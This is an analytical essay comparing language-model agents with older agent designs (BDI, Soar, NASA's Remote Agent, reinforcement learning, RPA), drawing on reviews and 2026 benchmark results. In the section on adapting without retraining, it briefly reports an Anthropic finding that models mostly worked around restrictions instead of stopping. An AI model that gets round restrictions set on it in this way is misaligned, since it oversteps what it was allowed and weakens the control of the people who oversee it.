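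The older definitions can also count against the newer systems. *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-agent Mark* (La Malfa and colleagues, 2025), which Wooldridge co-wrote, argues that many systems made of several language models lack autonomy, social interaction and a structured environment. If so, some systems that people call teams of agents don't fully meet the standard Botti wants to keep.

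### Two lineages

Abou Ali and Dornaika (2025) argue in *Agentic AI* that language-model agents differ in kind from earlier software. They think that describing these agents in the older vocabulary, a practice they call conceptual retrofitting, creates a "false sense of continuity". They distinguish a symbolic lineage, whose agents plan with explicit algorithms and keep a lasting internal state, from a neural lineage, whose agents generate their next step with some randomness and are coordinated by prompts.

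The belief–desire–intention (BDI) design of the 1990s is one example of the older vocabulary. A BDI agent stores its beliefs, its desires (what it would like to achieve) and its intentions (the goals it has committed to). It keeps each commitment until it achieves the goal, the goal becomes impossible or something more important replaces it. Botti suggests that a language-model agent is a modern version of this design, with prompts as its desires and the sequences of actions it generates as its intentions.

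Suppose both kinds of agent have to enter 50 invoices. The BDI agent's software holds the commitment and drops it only when a programmed condition is met. The language-model agent might write "enter all 50 invoices" in its notes and stop after 30, because nothing in a simple scaffold would make it continue. The complaint about retrofitting is justified here, because an engineer who heard that both agents had "intentions" could wrongly expect the second to be as persistent as the first.

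The evidence for two separate lineages is weaker. Abou Ali and Dornaika reviewed 90 publications, 78 from a systematic search and 12 older works added for background. They searched with separate lists of terms for the symbolic and neural lineages, plus some general terms, and then assigned each study to one of the two. They acknowledge that classifying hybrid systems sometimes required simplification. A review designed this way can describe the two groups, but it can't show that the field naturally divides into them.

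Reinforcement learning is especially hard to fit into this scheme. Researchers usually describe its problems as Markov decision processes, which specify the possible states, the available actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the rewards. Abou Ali and Dornaika put these processes in the symbolic lineage. They put deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, in the neural lineage and call it a bridge. But a Markov decision process describes a problem that either a symbolic or a neural system can solve.

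The recommender's choice between items A and B is a problem of this type. It has two states, in which the user has not seen B or has seen it, and two actions, showing A or showing B. Showing B moves the user to the second state, and the rewards are clicks. A programmer who knew how likely each click was could write a planner to compute the best choice for three steps. Q-learning could find the same answer by filling in a table through trial and error, and so could a neural network. All three recommenders would show B, although the planner belongs to the symbolic lineage and the network to the neural one.

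If their policies were frozen, all three would also fail the adaptation test, because they would keep showing B after it had stopped changing users. If the Q-learning program kept learning and experimenting, it would eventually switch to A. The test therefore separates systems that can still learn from those that can't, whether they use a table or a network. Developers also train language models with reinforcement learning, so that method doesn't separate them from earlier software.

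*Position* (2025), which argues against treating language-model agents as normal agents, identifies a different break from earlier software. Traditional agents carry a state from one step to the next, but a language model is stateless. It keeps no record of an exchange after it ends, so it won't recall what it agreed to do unless someone supplies the record again. This is true of the model alone, but an agent also includes scaffolding, which can store the record and return it to the model at each step, so the system as a whole does have a state.

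Systems that work by different mechanisms can still be the same kind of agent. Some thermostats contain a metal strip that bends as it warms, and others contain a microchip. Both kinds pass the feedback test and fail the adaptation test, because these tests concern what a system's actions do and how it responds, not what it is made of.

The mechanism still matters to anyone who has to check or repair the system. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) compares tool-using language models with an older design in which tools are lasting objects with defined operations. It finds the newer approach more adaptable to novel situations but less predictable and harder to verify. An engineer certifying an aircraft might put the two in separate categories for that reason alone. But to show that they are different kinds of agent, we would need a difference in what they can do.

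### Did earlier systems only carry out fixed tasks?

*From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* (2026) proposes that agentic systems differ in kind from earlier AI architectures because they can represent, evaluate and revise their own goals, whereas the earlier architectures "executed fixed task specifications".

Remote Agent is a counterexample to the first half of the claim. NASA gave it goals instead of commands, and it made a new plan when the camera wouldn't switch off. It also planned correctly for a set of asteroid goals that the team hadn't tested.

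The paper qualifies the claim by accepting that classical AI could plan and reason, and it describes early agents for managing business processes as designed to change their behaviour. The remaining difference is that older systems reasoned about how to reach goals they were given, while newer ones also reason about the goals themselves and what counts as success.

This division is also blurry. Remote Agent could drop low-priority goals that didn't fit into its schedule, though it couldn't question the priorities. A language-model agent can criticize its own objectives in writing and replace them, but many of these are subgoals that serve a user's request. For example, an agent that has to enter invoices might decide to correct the list of suppliers first. Remote Agent's planner likewise scheduled turns that nobody had specifically requested, because the spacecraft had to turn before it could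 take a photograph. To establish a difference in kind, researchers would have to show that language-model agents regularly revise the main goal as well. The paper offers a theory and some proposed measures of purposiveness, but it doesn't provide that evidence.

### Inheritance or reinvention?

Whether language-model agents descend from older ones is partly a historical question, which Fan and Lan (2026) examined one mechanism at a time in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*. They compared ten older designs, including BDI and the cognitive architecture Soar, with eight families of software for running language-model agents and 42 more specialized modern systems. They stopped adding systems to the collection on 26 July 2026.

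Fan and Lan gave each resemblance two codes. The E code records how the modern mechanism relates to the older one, and the D code records how fully the modern system implements it.

| Relation | Meaning | Depth | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | D0 | shares only an idea or a label |
| E1 | the modern source names the older design and connects its mechanism to it | D1 | offers an operation with a similar role |
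| E2 | has a corresponding structure that works in a corresponding way | D2 | has the relevant stored information and components |
| E3 | solves a similar problem with a different internal organization | D3 | a trigger sets the mechanism off automatically |
| E4 | has a similar structure, with no evidence of transfer | D4 | experience changes how the mechanism works later |

When Soar, for example, can't decide what to do next, it opens a separate subproblem, solves it, and stores the solution as a rule so that it won't get stuck in the same way again. Reflexion, a method for language-model agents, has the model review a failed attempt and use the lessons in its next one. Fan and Lan code this resemblance as E3 and D4. Both systems learn from failure, but Reflexion has no separate subproblem and doesn't work out exactly which conditions made a solution valid.

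Fan and Lan's full list contains 19 resemblances. Only one, between BDI and systems that combine a BDI controller with a language model, is coded as documented lineage. Of the rest, four are coded E2, thirteen E3 and one E4. Yet 18 of the 19 are coded D3 or D4. They conclude that modern agents have often arrived at similar mechanisms independently instead of inheriting them.

These figures don't show how common such mechanisms are, because Fan and Lan looked for the most fully developed examples. One person assigned the codes, which Fan and Lan call provisional. The E1 code also depends on what developers wrote down, so an engineer who learned about Soar at university and borrowed from it without saying so would not count as having inherited anything.

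Still, the review gives some support to both views. The break view is right that language-model agents mostly have no documented descent from the older designs. But their developers keep facing the same problems, such as how to recover from failure and when to abandon a plan, and often solve them in similar ways. Botti would expect this if the basic design had stayed the same, and it makes his warning about reinventing the wheel more convincing.

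### Goals in ordinary language

People can tell a language-model agent what they want in a sentence, whereas they set a thermostat's goal with a dial and a recommender's goal with a measure such as watch time. Botti describes the language model as a possible "universal interface" between goals in natural language and formal actions.

Software could follow instructions in ordinary language decades ago. Around 1970, Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU moved blocks in a simulated world in response to typed English instructions, and voice assistants set timers on request long before they used large language models. These programs could handle only a limited range of requests that their developers had prepared for. That range grew over time, so the difference is one of degree, although language models widened the range enormously.

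The way a goal is expressed does not make a system more of an agent. If someone tells a smart speaker to set the heating to 20 degrees, the thermostat works exactly as it would if they had turned the dial.

Ordinary language matters more when nobody has a way to measure the goal. A recommender's developers need a number to maximize, so they may choose watch time even if they really want viewers to be satisfied. A user can ask a language-model agent to make a report clearer without defining clarity, and the agent can choose which paragraphs to revise and when to stop. Its training may have relied on numerical rewards, but the user doesn't have to supply one for this task. But the agent may apply a different standard of clarity from the user's, and the user has no setting to check.

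### Breadth of tasks

*Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes language-model agents as a third paradigm, after symbolic agents and agents trained by reinforcement learning. An agent trained by reinforcement learning can excel at a particular control task but usually can't do much else. The survey reports that language-model agents can often work in new environments "zero-shot", meaning without examples or further training for the task.

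Some of this breadth comes from training on text about a very wide range of subjects, whereas a Go program trains only on Go. An office task that is new to a language-model agent may therefore still resemble many things in its training data. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's generality scale also has intermediate steps, with the Waymo car between AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The more striking change is that people can assign a new task with less setup. Remote Agent's planner could in principle have run a different spacecraft, but engineers would first have had to describe that spacecraft's parts and how they could fail. RPA software can automate many office jobs, but a developer has to build a script for each. The language-model agent in Průcha and colleagues' experiment took far less time to set up than the script. This is still a difference of degree, and it will vary from task to task.

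Breadth also doesn't guarantee agency. A chatbot that can discuss thousands of subjects fails the feedback test if it answers one question and stops, while a thermostat passes even though it only controls temperature.

### Actions composed while running

A scripted bot follows the steps its developer chose. A language-model agent works out its steps as it goes, and can write a new program if the available tools aren't enough. It therefore differs sharply from RPA, but much less from older planners.

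If a planner can schedule ten different activities and a plan has six steps, there are a million (10⁶) possible sequences. Even if most don't make sense, the planner may well produce a plan that none of its programmers considered. A chess program composes lines of play in the same way.

Language-model agents differ from typical planners in how each step must be described to them. In a typical planner, programmers describe every activity by its preconditions, which must hold before it starts, and its effects. For a spacecraft, "take photograph" might require the camera to be on and the spacecraft to be pointing at the target. The planner can then check a whole plan before carrying any of it out, but it can't use an activity that nobody has described in this way. A language-model agent can choose a tool after reading a short description in plain English, so it can use many more tools, but it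 may misinterpret what one of them does.

This is one reason language-model agents are harder to predict. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook chapter, describes them as less deterministic than other software and in that respect "more like humans than computers". But unpredictability alone can't make them different in kind. Nobody would call the Slammer worm more of an agent just because it chose its targets with a random-number generator.

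Developers are also adding the older checks to the newer systems. Fan and Lan describe GraSP, which arranges a language model's skills into a graph and gives each skill preconditions and effects. GraSP checks every step as it runs. If a step fails, it tries a limited repair, and if that doesn't work, it makes a new plan or lets the model choose its next actions one at a time. Remote Agent did something very similar when its executive tried another method for a failed task and then asked for a new plan. Older and newer systems therefore differ only in degree in how they compose actions while running, and some systems combine the planner's checks with the language model's flexibility.

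### Adapting without retraining

The fourth candidate is the ability to pass the adaptation test without any change to the trained model. Suppose someone has replaced the thermostat's heater with a cooler, and a language-model agent takes over from the thermostat. The room is at 18 degrees and the target is 20, so the agent switches the machine on. The next readings are 17.5 and 17. A capable model could work out that the machine is cooling the room, switch it off and tell someone. Nobody would need to write a rule for this or retrain the model. A frozen Go network or recommender generally can't do anything comparable.

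Experiments on goal-directedness provide some evidence that models adapt in this way, but imperfectly. Arghal and colleagues' small model always picked up the key when it needed to open a door, and in most runs it ignored the key when there was no door. Its lapses suggest that an old association with keys still influenced it somewhat. The model could see from the map that the door was gone, so the experiment doesn't show whether it could have discovered a change in the effects of its actions.

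ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments, tests discovery more directly. A player gets no instructions and has to find out what its actions do and what the goal is. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) reported that people could solve every environment, while the leading models at the time scored under 1%.

By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard set-up and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, from the same month, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard set-up.

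These scores are good evidence that the best models can learn what their actions do while they are running. Astra's two results differ by almost 30 points, which shows how much can depend on the software around a model, so it makes sense to credit the ability to the whole agent. We can't tell from the scores how much the models benefited from training on similar games.

Learning what an unfamiliar action does is also slightly different from noticing that a familiar one has changed. Swapping the effects of two buttons halfway through a game, without telling the player, would match the adaptation test more closely. The player would have to give up a belief that had been correct until then. Judging from the useless key, this could be harder for a model than starting without expectations.

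Abel and colleagues might object that a model with fixed parameters hasn't changed its policy, because a single policy maps everything it has observed so far to its next action, and new observations only change the action. Remote Agent raised the same choice of frame, and here too we can say that the system has adapted because nobody specified the response in advance. The case is stronger here because a model playing one of these games has to work out the rules for itself, while Remote Agent relied on its engineers' description of the spacecraft.

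Outside games, people don't always want software to find another way when it is blocked. A scripted bot stops when it can't find the button it needs, but Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports that the company's models had mostly worked around restrictions instead of stopping.

Some older software also adapts without a person redesigning it. A recommender that keeps retraining can respond to changes in its users within days or weeks. Calvano and colleagues' pricing algorithms learned from the effects of their own prices, but very slowly. A language-model agent can sometimes adapt within a single task, and to a much wider range of changes. The differences in speed and range are very large, but there are intermediate cases.

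If adapting this quickly marks a new kind of agent, not all language-model agents are of that kind. Companies were already selling language-model agents in March 2026, when the leading models could do almost nothing on ARC-AGI-3. Those models may have adapted well enough in more familiar settings, but on this evidence the sharpest change came between the agents of March and those of November.
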